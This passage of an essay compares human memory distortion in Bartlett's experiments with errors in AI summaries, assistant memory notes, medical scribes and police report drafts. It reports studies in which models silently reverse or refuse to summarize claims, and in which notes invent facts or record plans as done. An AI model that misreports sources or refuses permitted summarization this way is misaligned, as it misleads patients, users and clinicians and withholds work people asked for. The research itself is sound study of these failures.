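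The experiment by Afendulev and colleagues comes closest to making a model work from a memory trace. They used hybrid models, which keep their input in two forms. One is a cache with an entry for every token, which lets the model look up exact words. The other is a fixed-size state that the model updates as it reads, more like a running summary. The researchers had a model read a list, deleted either the cache or the state, and asked the model whether a certain word had been on the list.

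With both forms intact, no model accepted a missing related word. The four main models did so between 45 and 99 percent of the time with only the compressed state. Falcon-H1 7B had the highest rate, but its figure is the least informative because it also accepted 18 percent of unrelated words. A larger Qwen model accepted 29 percent in a single run. From the compressed state alone, these models couldn't retrieve any exact values from a short dictionary, but often still followed an earlier instruction about which language to use.

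Deleting half of a model's stored input creates a condition that was absent from its training, which could cause some of the errors. But in a separate test, the researchers combined the cache from one text with the state from another. The facts in the answer followed the cache and the language followed the state, so the two have separate roles even when nothing is deleted. The experiment used lists of words, and finding a word familiar is different from inventing a motive. Still, it shows that a model can make the same error people do when it loses the exact source, and avoid it when it has the source.

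### What else could produce the errors?

If an ordinary summary changes what the source says even though the model can still consult the source, other explanations become more plausible. They predict different errors, so they can be tested.

| Explanation | Errors it predicts | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations fill gaps left by a lost or unclear source | Ordinary replacements and added reasons, mostly where the source is missing or ambiguous | Access to a clear source |
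| The instruction asks for a shorter text | Loss of whatever seems least important, with few additions | An instruction to keep everything |
| Training rewards a measured and helpful tone | The same softening and tidying on many subjects, including invented ones | Different training or a request for another style |
| Stored knowledge overrides the source | Changes where the source contradicts what the model learned, towards what it learned | Material on which the model has no firm knowledge |
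| The model uses long inputs poorly | Losses and mix-ups that depend on length and position | A shorter or reordered source |

The instruction to shorten explains many omissions, since a strong model preserved nearly everything in Zeng's work briefs when told to restate them in full. It doesn't explain why a summary would turn one opponent's complaint into a forecast. Training for tone could explain why models removed the anger from texts they relayed and recast disagreements as frameworks, whatever the subject, but it wouldn't on its own explain why a person in a story was given a new motive.

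Strong models now handle long inputs better than they once did, at least when the task is to find a fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions. For the small Qwen3 1.7B, the difference was 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish.

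Length still seems to matter for summarizing, which takes more than finding one fact. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries were more faithful, by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third, though longer papers may also be harder in other ways. Order can matter too. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a study in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first. Such an error can make an account one-sided, but it gives no reason to expect strange details to become ordinary.

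### When a document contradicts what a model learned

Of the rival causes, a model's stored knowledge looks most like a schema. One of Bartlett's participants decided that "Ghosts" was a clan, adjusting the text to fit what he thought possible. A model might do the same to a document that contradicts its training.

Current models mostly follow the document on harmless facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on 450 questions, such as who directed a film, each preceded by a sentence with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models had first given their own answer, these figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent.

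Well-known facts were harder to override. In the version where models had already answered, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document for 85 percent of the least-known subjects but only 54 percent of the best-known. We would expect this if stored knowledge acted as a prior. Jeripity Venkata also explains why two older studies disagreed. The first swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, and models ignored the document about 47 percent of the time. The second used fluent new passages, and models followed the document about 96 percent of the time.

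Summaries of more sensitive claims show a much larger effect. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair used the same template, but one claim agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other contradicted it. Models had to summarize each document in one sentence. The main measure was

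faithfulness gap = faithful share of agreeing documents − faithful share of contradicting documents

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, even if a separate note then disputed it. Every model summarized agreeing documents faithfully more often than contradicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99 percent of its summaries faithful for agreeing documents and 66.7 percent for contradicting ones.

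The gap combines very different failures, including refusals, which leave the reader without a summary, and silent reversals, which give the reader a false summary that looks normal. In the example of a reversal that Zahraei and colleagues gave their automatic judge, a document says that a study confirmed 2 + 2 = 5 and the summary says that it confirmed 2 + 2 = 4. When the claims touched on safety or social bias, Claude refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the contradicting documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3 percent. One version of Tulu 3 70B reversed 46.9 percent.

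Training also contributes. Before Tulu 3 70B learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it reversed only 6.2 percent of the same documents. When Zahraei and colleagues trained a smaller model with preference pairs that favoured faithful summaries, its overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing safety examples from the training data reduced the gap much less overall, from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although it helped more on safety-related documents. So for a reversal to happen, the model needs to have learned that a claim is false, and its training affects whether it will repeat the claim anyway.

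Forgetting can't explain these results, because the documents averaged only 264 words and stayed in the input. Asking for the conclusion in nearly the document's own words reduced the gap for most open-weight models, but Claude's gap rose to 45.4 points. An instruction to report only what the document states helped most models but made five of the 15 worse.

When models retold 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they almost never reversed a claim. They usually weakened it, for example by writing that the post "claims" something. In a record, this may be harmless or even useful, because it makes clear whose claim it is.

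The gap was close to zero for political, moral and other claims on which models had no firm knowledge. A witness's account of an ordinary afternoon is more like those claims than like a study that contradicts arithmetic. Stored knowledge is therefore a serious danger when a person says something that a model has learned to treat as false, but it doesn't explain well why a model would lose a remark about arrows. There also seems to be no simple switch between stored knowledge and the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which parts of a network that favoured one or the other changed roles when the conflict between them changed slightly.

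### Why "The War of the Ghosts" is a poor test

Giving a model Bartlett's own story and looking for boats and fishing in its retelling would be an unreliable test, because the story has been in print for more than a century and textbooks and web pages repeat its famous distortions. A model that learned the original in training could reproduce it accurately without relying on the copy in the prompt. It could also repeat distortions it had learned, which would make its way of retelling seem more human than it is.

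Models recognize famous memory tests. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, found in trial runs that Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing words of the classic lists, so he replaced them with new lists built from data on word associations. The model never accepted a missing word from the new lists, even when it answered from its own notes. Zou points out that a word the model never wrote down cannot turn up when it reads its notes. De Langis and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Afendulev and colleagues all used published lists. Recognition may have helped the models in the first two studies, but it can't easily explain the results of Afendulev and colleagues, because the same model answered correctly or wrongly depending on what they deleted.

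A model retelling Bartlett's story may draw on its training text. One could check for this by changing "seals" to "otters" and "Egulac" to an invented name. If the retelling still mentioned seals, the model would be drawing on its training text. This check would catch only some cases, so new stories would be safer.

### A proposal for a better test

Writers could produce about 40 new stories of equal length, set in several cultures, and keep them unpublished until the experiment ends. Each story would have an ordinary version and a strange one. For example, Ilse ties up her boat before going ashore in the ordinary version and fills her left shoe with salt in the strange one. The two versions would otherwise be identical, as in *MemoReason* (2026), which uses identical templates to compare factual documents with fictitious ones.

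To vary background knowledge directly, the experiment would first give half of the people and half of the model runs a page about Ilse's island, where salt in a shoe protects against drowning. The other half would get a page about an island where it is a sign of mourning. If background knowledge guides the retelling, the two groups should explain the salt differently. Comparing readers from different cultures, or models with different training, would then show whether knowledge they already had has the same effect.

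People and models would both retell some stories with the text in view and others without it. Researchers would take the page away from people and wait. For models, they could delete the exact cache, as Afendulev and colleagues did, or start a new session that contains only the model's short notes. Neither method is the same as human forgetting, so researchers would need to report the results separately. The main instruction would be to retell the whole story with no length limit, and a second would be to give a shorter version.

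Coders who don't know whether a person or a model wrote each version would mark every added reason and decide whether the source implies it. They would count "She put salt in her shoe to keep her foot dry" as an unsupported reason and leaving out the shoe as an omission. They would also record replacements, such as sand for salt.

If lost memory is the shared cause, both people and models should add more unsupported reasons when they can no longer see the text, especially to the strange versions. If models add just as many with the text in view, their training or the instruction is a likelier cause. If people explained the salt even with the text in view, memory would matter less to rationalization in people than the usual reading of Bartlett suggests.

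## What happens when an assistant's notes replace what the user said?

An assistant that remembers its users between chats works under conditions closer to Bartlett's than a model summarizing a report does. It often answers from short notes that a model wrote earlier, without the original conversation in its input. If models fill gaps because they have lost the source, the gap-filling should show in these notes.

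### From a conversation to a stored note

Products differ in the details, but *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages: writing a note, updating the stored notes, retrieving some of them and answering. Suppose a user writes, "My sister thinks I should open a bakery. I might look at some shops in spring, but I'd hate to give up nursing." The table shows what happens to this invented remark when the process goes wrong.

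| Stage | What the system does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A model turns the conversation into a short note. | "User may look at shops for a bakery in spring. Reluctant to leave nursing." |
| Update | After a later chat about ovens, a model merges the new note with the old one. | "User is opening a bakery and comparing ovens." |
| Retrieve | Months later the user asks for help with a CV, and the software looks for relevant notes. | The merged note goes into the prompt. The original remark does not. |
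| Answer | A model replies, using the note. | It suggests cutting the nursing jobs to make room for the bakery. |

A single product therefore contains a transmission chain like those in which separate models pass a text along, and the user normally sees only the first and last links.

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed how and when their assistants write notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT at first saved a note mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. Since 2025 a background process has also used past chats to build ChatGPT's memory, and the version released in June 2026 relies on this process much more. Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended. Claude now adds to short files, sorted by topic, during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026).

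Both assistants can also look up old chats, so the user's original words may still be available. But they are in the model's input only if the software fetches them.

### A plan becomes something the user is already doing

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how often notes go beyond the conversation, using 400 notes that two programs had written from long conversations. Half of the notes came from conversations in *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that separately measures errors in writing, updating and using notes. Two model instances judged whether the earlier conversation supported everything in each note, including any links between facts, and a third settled their disagreements. People who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 96 percent of them. Of the 391 notes with a clear verdict, 78, or one in five, were not fully supported.

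One of these notes was about a user called Sharon Brown, who hoped to set up a sports academy. The conversation also described her social network as supportive. According to the note, she "is actively building" the academy and her network supported this effort. The note overstated certainty by presenting her hope as work already under way, and it combined two facts from the conversation into a claim that nobody had made.

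Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting and found that two kinds of distortion rose steeply. These were temporal drift, a change in when an event is said to happen, and modality drift, a change in whether it is said to be planned, uncertain or real.

| Model | Distortion | When first written | By the fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Temporal drift | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Modality drift | 15.8% | 78.1% |
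| Qwen | Temporal drift | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Modality drift | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao acknowledge that the set of notes and the settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not have caused the whole increase. Modality drift also includes the reverse error, where a note records a fact as a plan, so we can't conclude that nine out of ten plans became facts.

Some products deliberately update the timing and status of events in their notes. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. This stops the assistant from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But if the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, a revision based on the date alone would record a trip that did not happen.

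### What happens to a wrong note?

A later conversation might correct a faulty note, or the model might detect the problem when it answers. Jiang and colleagues tested this by altering notes that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had made from long conversations with text and images. In 133 cases they replaced a fact with a plausible wrong value, and in 130 they removed the fact. The system then processed the rest of the conversation, merging notes as usual, before answering a question about the fact. For comparison, they repeated each run with an edit that only reordered the sentences in the note.

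| | Wrong value | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Error still in the notes at the end | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers after the planted error | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers after the harmless edit | 2% | 3% |
| Share of the wrong answers that quoted the affected note | 97% | 62% |

A wrong value in the notes did more damage than a missing one and was also more likely to last. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the system had no other evidence, but by only 10 when another note or a stored image still supported the right answer.

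When the researchers asked the model to check its own work without telling it that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. The note it had cited did support its answer. A citation to a note can therefore make an answer look well founded even when the user never said what is in the note.

Planted errors show what a mistake does, but not how often mistakes arise on their own. To study that, Jiang and colleagues examined a smaller system's own failures. The system answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly, and they traced 394 of these failures to a particular stage. Of these 394, 34 percent began when the system retrieved its notes, 18 percent when it wrote them and 10 percent when it updated them. The rest began when the model answered, even though its notes were adequate.

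Liu and Zhao measured the effect of a single note more directly. They gave three models a correct note, a distorted one or none, and kept everything else the same. On questions about the distorted detail, the distorted note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with the correct one. A large effect is expected when the question targets the changed detail, but it shows that the models almost always relied on the note. Removing a note needed for the answer raised the failure rate at least as much, by 93 to 99.5 points. However, a model without a note can at least respond that it has no record, and all three did so in at least 80 percent of control trials.

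Another model could check each note before the assistant stores it, but this isn't reliable yet. Liu and Zhao tried three models as checkers, and the models accepted between 59 and 90 percent of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method.

A controlled experiment suggests why. One checker accepted 88 percent of the false notes when the conversation contained details that could plausibly be combined into a false claim, compared with 10 percent when irrelevant passages of the same length replaced those details. A checker that finds both the academy and the supportive friends in the conversation may fail to detect that nobody connected them.

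Stricter checking can also cause valid notes to be rejected. When Liu and Zhao asked the Gemma checker to confirm four additional facts, all of them true, the share of valid notes it accepted fell from 93 to 3 percent.

### Does it help to keep the original episodes?

Assistants also write notes for themselves about how to do a task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied such notes in simulated household chores, online shopping, science tasks, app use and coloured-grid puzzles. They compare how these notes change when rewritten to what Bartlett saw when people retold a story. Each rewrite smooths the notes and can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies.

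In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 solved 19 grid puzzles without notes, then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. When it wrote all the lessons at once, it still solved every puzzle, but when it updated its notes after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6 percent after ten rounds. Because the solutions were correct, the damage must have come from the notes.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do with its notes on a larger stream of puzzles.

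| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original episodes and write no notes | 76.6% |

Forbidding edits while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by about 21 points. Among the versions that could only add notes, hiding the old notes raised it by 20 points. So an early note can spoil later ones even if it is never changed, much as people in Harry Kay's experiment kept returning to their own first version of a story. But no way of writing notes did as well as keeping the episodes.

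Newer models that managed their own notes also saw their scores rise and then fall. GPT-5.5 went from 78 percent without notes to a peak of 80, then fell to 68 by the 400th step. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40 percent without notes to 58, then fell to 48, so it still did better with notes than without them.

Using the original episodes did not always produce the highest score. On the app tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 percent with one method of writing lessons and at most 70 percent with all or some of the original episodes. Storing everything also becomes impractical as the history grows.

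These experiments support keeping the source, although they measured whether notes helped a model solve problems, and a lesson can be useful without being a faithful account. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with conversations. Their repair method can rewrite a faulty note from the original turns, and with repairs, accuracy on questions about conflicting information rose from 46 to 73 percent. They attribute the gain mainly to restoring details that the first note had lost and that only the original conversation could supply.

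### An assistant that answers on someone's behalf

The notes matter even more when somebody else relies on them. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) built a system in which one Claude-based agent interviews a person, a second turns the interview into structured notes, and a third answers other people's questions from those notes. A reviewer could question the third agent about a paper without reading it or speaking to its author.

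They tested the system on five published computer science papers. The notes captured the main contributions with roughly 85 to 90 percent accuracy, but the detailed methods and statistics with only 60 to 70 percent. The system kept turning specifics into generalities. In their example, an author reports "94.3% accuracy" and the notes record only that accuracy was high. The notes also tended to replace conversational language with formal academic phrasing.

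The second agent's notes also sometimes included connections or implications that the author had not stated. Some were reasonable, but the second agent did not adequately distinguish them from what the author had said, and the third agent presented everything with equal confidence. When the notes did not contain the answer to a question, the third agent made one up 31 percent of the time.

The notes also varied from run to run. Rafi and colleagues processed one interview ten times at different temperatures, and a limitation the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten sets. Whether a reviewer learned about the limitation would have depended partly on chance.

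This was a small preliminary test of 50 questions, and the percentages shouldn't be taken as typical of current assistants. But the notes don't distinguish statements from inferences, which is a flaw in their design, so a better model would not necessarily fix it. If the notes have no place to mark an inference, later readers can't tell it from a statement.

### Do the notes complete the account or only lose detail?

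An assistant's notes can both lose information and add it. A note that replaces "94.3%" with "high accuracy" loses detail, as does one that records a lesson without its conditions. But many of the errors in notes about users add something. Liu and Zhao broke 160 notes down into 631 separate claims, and only four of those claims contradicted the conversation. Unsupported notes usually went beyond what the user had said.

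Some of the additions are close to rationalization. One user, Sam, said he was learning to draw and separately complained about a new phone. The note recorded that Sam had taken up drawing "despite occasional frustration with his progress". This moved his frustration from the phone to the drawing and turned two unrelated remarks into a familiar story about a beginner.

Another user was learning about body modifications for a car, and the note listed them among the work already done. This error, like the one about the academy, is literally completion, because the note turns an unfinished project into a finished or active one.

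Other errors don't make the account any more sensible. Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but the assistant recorded the four months as time spent on the violin. This error resembles the false pairs of objects and locations that GPT-4.1 accepted when many pairs overlapped. The assistant also recorded Calvin's continuing collaboration with the singer Frank Ocean as a new one.

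Liu and Zhao chose these cases to illustrate different kinds of error, and nobody has counted how many of the 78 unsupported notes made the user's account tidier. The evidence for completion is stronger here than for single summaries, but it does not show that losing access to the source causes the drift. Between 7 and 16 percent of notes already showed drift when the model first wrote them, with the conversation still available. Drift then rose steeply, as we would expect if losing the conversation made it worse. One could test this by having the same model rewrite the same notes four times, with and without the original conversation in the prompt.

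### What users can see, correct and delete

Often only the user can tell that a note is wrong, so it matters what companies show them. The table compares the controls described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* in late 2026. Some controls depend on the user's plan, region or version.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
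| What users can read | A summary that may omit some of what ChatGPT remembers. An older version lists individual notes. | Every remembered topic, in files they can open |
| How they can correct it | By typing a correction, editing the summary or telling ChatGPT | By editing a topic or telling Claude |
| What remains after they delete a chat | Possibly a separate saved note | The notes made from that chat |
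| How they can get back to the original words | Links to past chats may appear under an answer. | Searches of past chats, on paid plans, include links to them. |

Google offers similar controls for Gemini. Its help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, explains how users can find, edit or delete what they have asked Gemini to save.

These controls are useful but have gaps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring something up, but it doesn't delete the original source. The links under an answer may not show everything that influenced it. So even if a user reads the summary and finds no mistake, the assistant may still be relying on one.

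Deleting a chat can make a faulty note harder to correct. If Sharon Brown deleted the conversation about her academy but the note remained, the assistant could keep treating the academy as under way, and no one could look up what she had said.

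## How accurate are AI-written notes of what people said?

People who use a chatbot can read and correct its notes, but a patient or an asylum seeker may never see the notes that a model drafts about them. Once a professional approves those notes, other people treat them as a record. The best evidence on their accuracy comes from medicine, where researchers have compared notes with recordings. Errors are common in these studies, but the rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as an error.

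### From a consultation to a signed note

An AI medical scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient. A speech recognizer transcribes it, a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, and the clinician is responsible for checking the note before signing it.

Most of the errors seem to arise when the language model writes the note. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five products on recordings of 14 simulated visits between December 2024 and February 2025. Four of the products also produced transcripts, which averaged about 14 errors that could have affected the note. Only about a fifth of these errors, or roughly three per visit, did affect it. The notes averaged 16.4 errors each, so mishearing can probably explain only a minority of them.

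Anderson and colleagues found these errors by checking each note against a list of key facts. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3 percent of the facts, and omissions made up 76.3 percent of the errors. The products often made errors on different facts, and only 36 percent of the facts were correct in all five notes.

### How often are the notes wrong?

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 356 draft notes from real visits. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, judged the drafts about their own patients in the summer of 2024. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines 565 notes that three unnamed commercial products made from 142 test consultations. Most of these notes date from August 2026. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario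 Government* (2026) reviews how the province chose 20 approved AI scribes. Each vendor had submitted notes made from the same two simulated recordings.

| | Invented content | Omissions | Wrong or misattributed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, share of notes | 11.5% | 18% | 9.3% |
| Fox and colleagues, share of confirmed errors | 29.3% | 23.1% | 33.5% |
| Ontario, products affected (of 20) | 9 | 17 (mental-health details) | 12 (wrong drug) |

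The rows count different things, so they can't be ranked. The physicians at Davis judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could have missed omissions of details they had forgotten themselves. In Ontario, the evaluators didn't watch the vendors produce their notes, and the vendors could have run the recordings several times, so the results may be too favourable. Accuracy counted for only 4 percent of a vendor's score, and a vendor could get zero for it and still be approved.

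Fox and colleagues measured how much the number of errors found depends on the standard of review. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors and kept 5,898 candidates after discarding the less important ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each candidate with the full transcript and were told to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The review confirmed 618 findings, many of them duplicates, in 31.3 percent of the notes.

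The products had no access to patient records, and they often invented a name, sex or date. One note called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls to 24.8 percent.

Fox and colleagues then repeated the review on about a fifth of the notes, using the same model and evidence but a more lenient instruction to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of candidate errors the model confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent.

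Two clinicians separately checked samples of the findings and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. They also saw 13 possible errors that the strict review had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real. The strict count is therefore probably too low, although the clinicians may have been inclined to accept any error pointed out to them.

Differences in standards may also help explain why omissions made up 76.3 percent of the errors Anderson and colleagues found but 23.1 percent of those Fox and colleagues found. The results look more alike when counted as a share of notes. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 percent of notes, and the physicians at Davis reported them in 18 percent.

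### A splint that nobody applied

Gefen's *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (August 2026) reports on a patient who had agreed to AI transcription. A medical letter later described her as having used psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never done.

Tracing how such an error enters a note requires the conversation as well as the note. Fox and colleagues had both for a test consultation in which the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica" and chose a wrist brace instead. One product's note still read "Thumb spica applied", and another's also recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received.

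The product that wrote "Thumb spica applied" had received a written transcript instead of audio, so mishearing can't have caused its error. The transcript included the correction, but the model kept the clinician's original proposal and recorded it as already done. In some of the notes, the treatment plan contradicted the statement about the splint, which might have alerted a careful reader.

### Do the notes fill gaps or leave them?

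Fox and colleagues grouped their findings by type of error, which gives some evidence about the direction of the errors. The table shows some of the groups, with an example of each.

| In the consultation | In the note | Consultations with this kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A heart tracing still has to be arranged | The tracing took place in the clinic today | 11 |
| A patient describes symptoms by telephone | The clinician observed them in an examination | 10 |
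| Something happened "yesterday" | It happened on a specific calendar date | 17 |
| The clinician offers a choice of two antibiotics | The clinician prescribed both | 4 |
| A patient reports inflamed knees | The patient denies swelling and redness | 4 |
| The clinician names a likely diagnosis | No diagnosis | 22 |
| Sudden weight gain is a reason to seek help urgently | It is a matter for a routine appointment | 4 |

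The notes made the heart tracing, the telephone examination, the date and the antibiotics more complete or more definite than what people had said. An assistant's notes did the same to the user's planned sports academy. Medical notes normally have spaces for examination findings and treatment, which may make a model more likely to fill them.

Other errors have the opposite effect and make a note less coherent or less definite. Some notes left out the diagnosis, which makes the advice that follows harder to understand, and all of these omissions came from one product. In one of the visits that Anderson and colleagues simulated, a doctor decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start a specific antibiotic. According to one product's note, the doctor would consider admission and give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. This was the only error in the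 study that the reviewers thought could be fatal.

Fox and colleagues searched specifically for plans recorded as done and possibilities recorded as definite, but not for the reverse, so their counts can't show which is more common. Anderson and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Fox and colleagues also didn't separately count how often a note made symptoms fit a typical diagnosis, made a hesitant account orderly or replaced a patient's words with medical terms.

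AI scribes can turn unfamiliar words into familiar ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic that worked in Dutch with a scribe from the medical-records company Epic. The scribe turned the name of the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". In another draft, after a patient had described their history of cancer, the scribe recorded "continue chemotherapy" as the cardiologist's advice. These examples don't establish a general tendency.

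An AI scribe can also record an interpreter's omission as a denial. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five medical visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes. They tested two scribes in August 2025, one of which used GPT-4o. The first scribe's notes repeated or built on 55 percent of the mistakes, and the second scribe's notes did so for 60 percent.

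In one scene, the patient says in Spanish that he doesn't hear well and sometimes has ringing in his right ear. The interpreter mentions only the ringing. One scribe wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", although he had just described one. In another scene, the clinician asks about black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asks only about the blood. The patient says no, but both scribes wrote that the patient denied both symptoms.

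Gaps led to further changes in Bartlett's chains in a similar way, but the scribes also had the Spanish speech to work from. One scribe used it to recover two details the interpreter had left out, a wheeze and a yellow crust on a rash.

### Would people write better notes?

Clinicians also forget and omit things, so the error rates are more useful alongside a human comparison. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters, who weren't told who wrote each note, gave the clinicians higher scores on average for every visit. The gap was widest for a back pain visit with background noise, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to the medical information service epocrates.

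The clinicians in that study worked from a recording and had no patient to look after. A tired doctor writing up ten visits in the evening might do worse. The scores measured accuracy along with other qualities, such as organization and usefulness. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which two ratings of the same emergency notes, made on a version of this scale, hardly agreed (correlation 0.07).

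Other comparisons favour AI scribes more. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that AI notes score well for organization and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them. A vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite found hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and in 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation.

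The clearest benefits are to clinicians' attention and time. The cardiology clinic found that doctors could look at their patients instead of the keyboard, and documentation time per visit fell by about 30 percent in its first evaluation. Elsewhere the gains were smaller. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* reports no significant reduction in the time clinicians spent on records after hours. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction in a trial in one medical group.

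### How well do clinicians check the drafts?

Some clinicians edit drafts much more than others. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, of which physicians left 14.9 percent unchanged. The median share of words changed was 9 percent, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

Physicians may have checked some of the notes they left unedited and found nothing to change, since they found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they formally assessed. But 5.3 percent of those drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, and editing figures alone can't show whether physicians caught such errors in everyday use.

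Research on related tasks gives reason to doubt that human review reliably catches errors in AI-written notes. Anderson and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients and often failed to notice medically relevant errors. They also cite a study of dictated notes in which significant errors remained after a professional transcriptionist and a physician had both reviewed the notes.

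Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to remember what is missing. Automated reviewers also have trouble with them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study of three scribes. One of its prompts has the reviewing model consider each thing in the note that differs in wording from the transcript, but if the note leaves out a patient's allergy, it contains no wording about the allergy to compare.

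Doctors in Ontario received guidelines on reviewing AI-written notes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed them. The television station CHCH reported that Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, said the errors had arisen only in testing and that practitioners would always review the notes. The auditors' evidence came from tests, so it doesn't show how many errors reached patients' files. But requiring someone to review a note doesn't mean they will find its errors.

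### Police reports from body-camera audio

Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, is the best-known product for drafting police reports. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) reported that police in Oklahoma City were using it by August 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the recorded speech into a report and does not use the video. The officer then edits the draft and fills in or deletes its bracketed placeholders.

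In a sample draft from Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, a driver warned for speeding near a school "expressed appreciation for the warning" and "assured" the officer that he would keep to the limit. Drivers rarely talk like this, so the draft probably replaces his words with the usual language of police reports, though an officer might have done the same. The draft leaves a placeholder for the officer to explain why he gave a warning instead of a citation, rather than inventing a reason.

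Placeholders are a sensible way to handle what the recording doesn't reveal, provided officers fill them in. EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who noted that the camera's audio can't capture something an officer saw but didn't mention. An officer who adds such details later is working from memory, as with an ordinary report.

EFF argues that Axon designed Draft One in a way that prevents police chiefs and independent researchers from meaningfully auditing its use. To tell what the model got wrong and what the officer corrected or missed, researchers would need the recording, the first draft and the officer's final version. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warns that mistakes in transcribing unclear audio could compound a language model's own inventions. This is plausible, but the ACLU doesn't measure how often it happens.

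Draft One may not save much time either. EFF reports that a study of it found no real time savings. Mistakes also slowed down an officer using Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names and addresses. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, he complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes.

### Social-care records

Social workers use similar tools to document conversations with the people in their care. In Newcastle, England, a tool called Magic Notes produces a transcript and notes. Staff must check the transcript and correct any errors or omissions before pasting the text into the case system, according to Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*. The notes then inform assessments and care plans.

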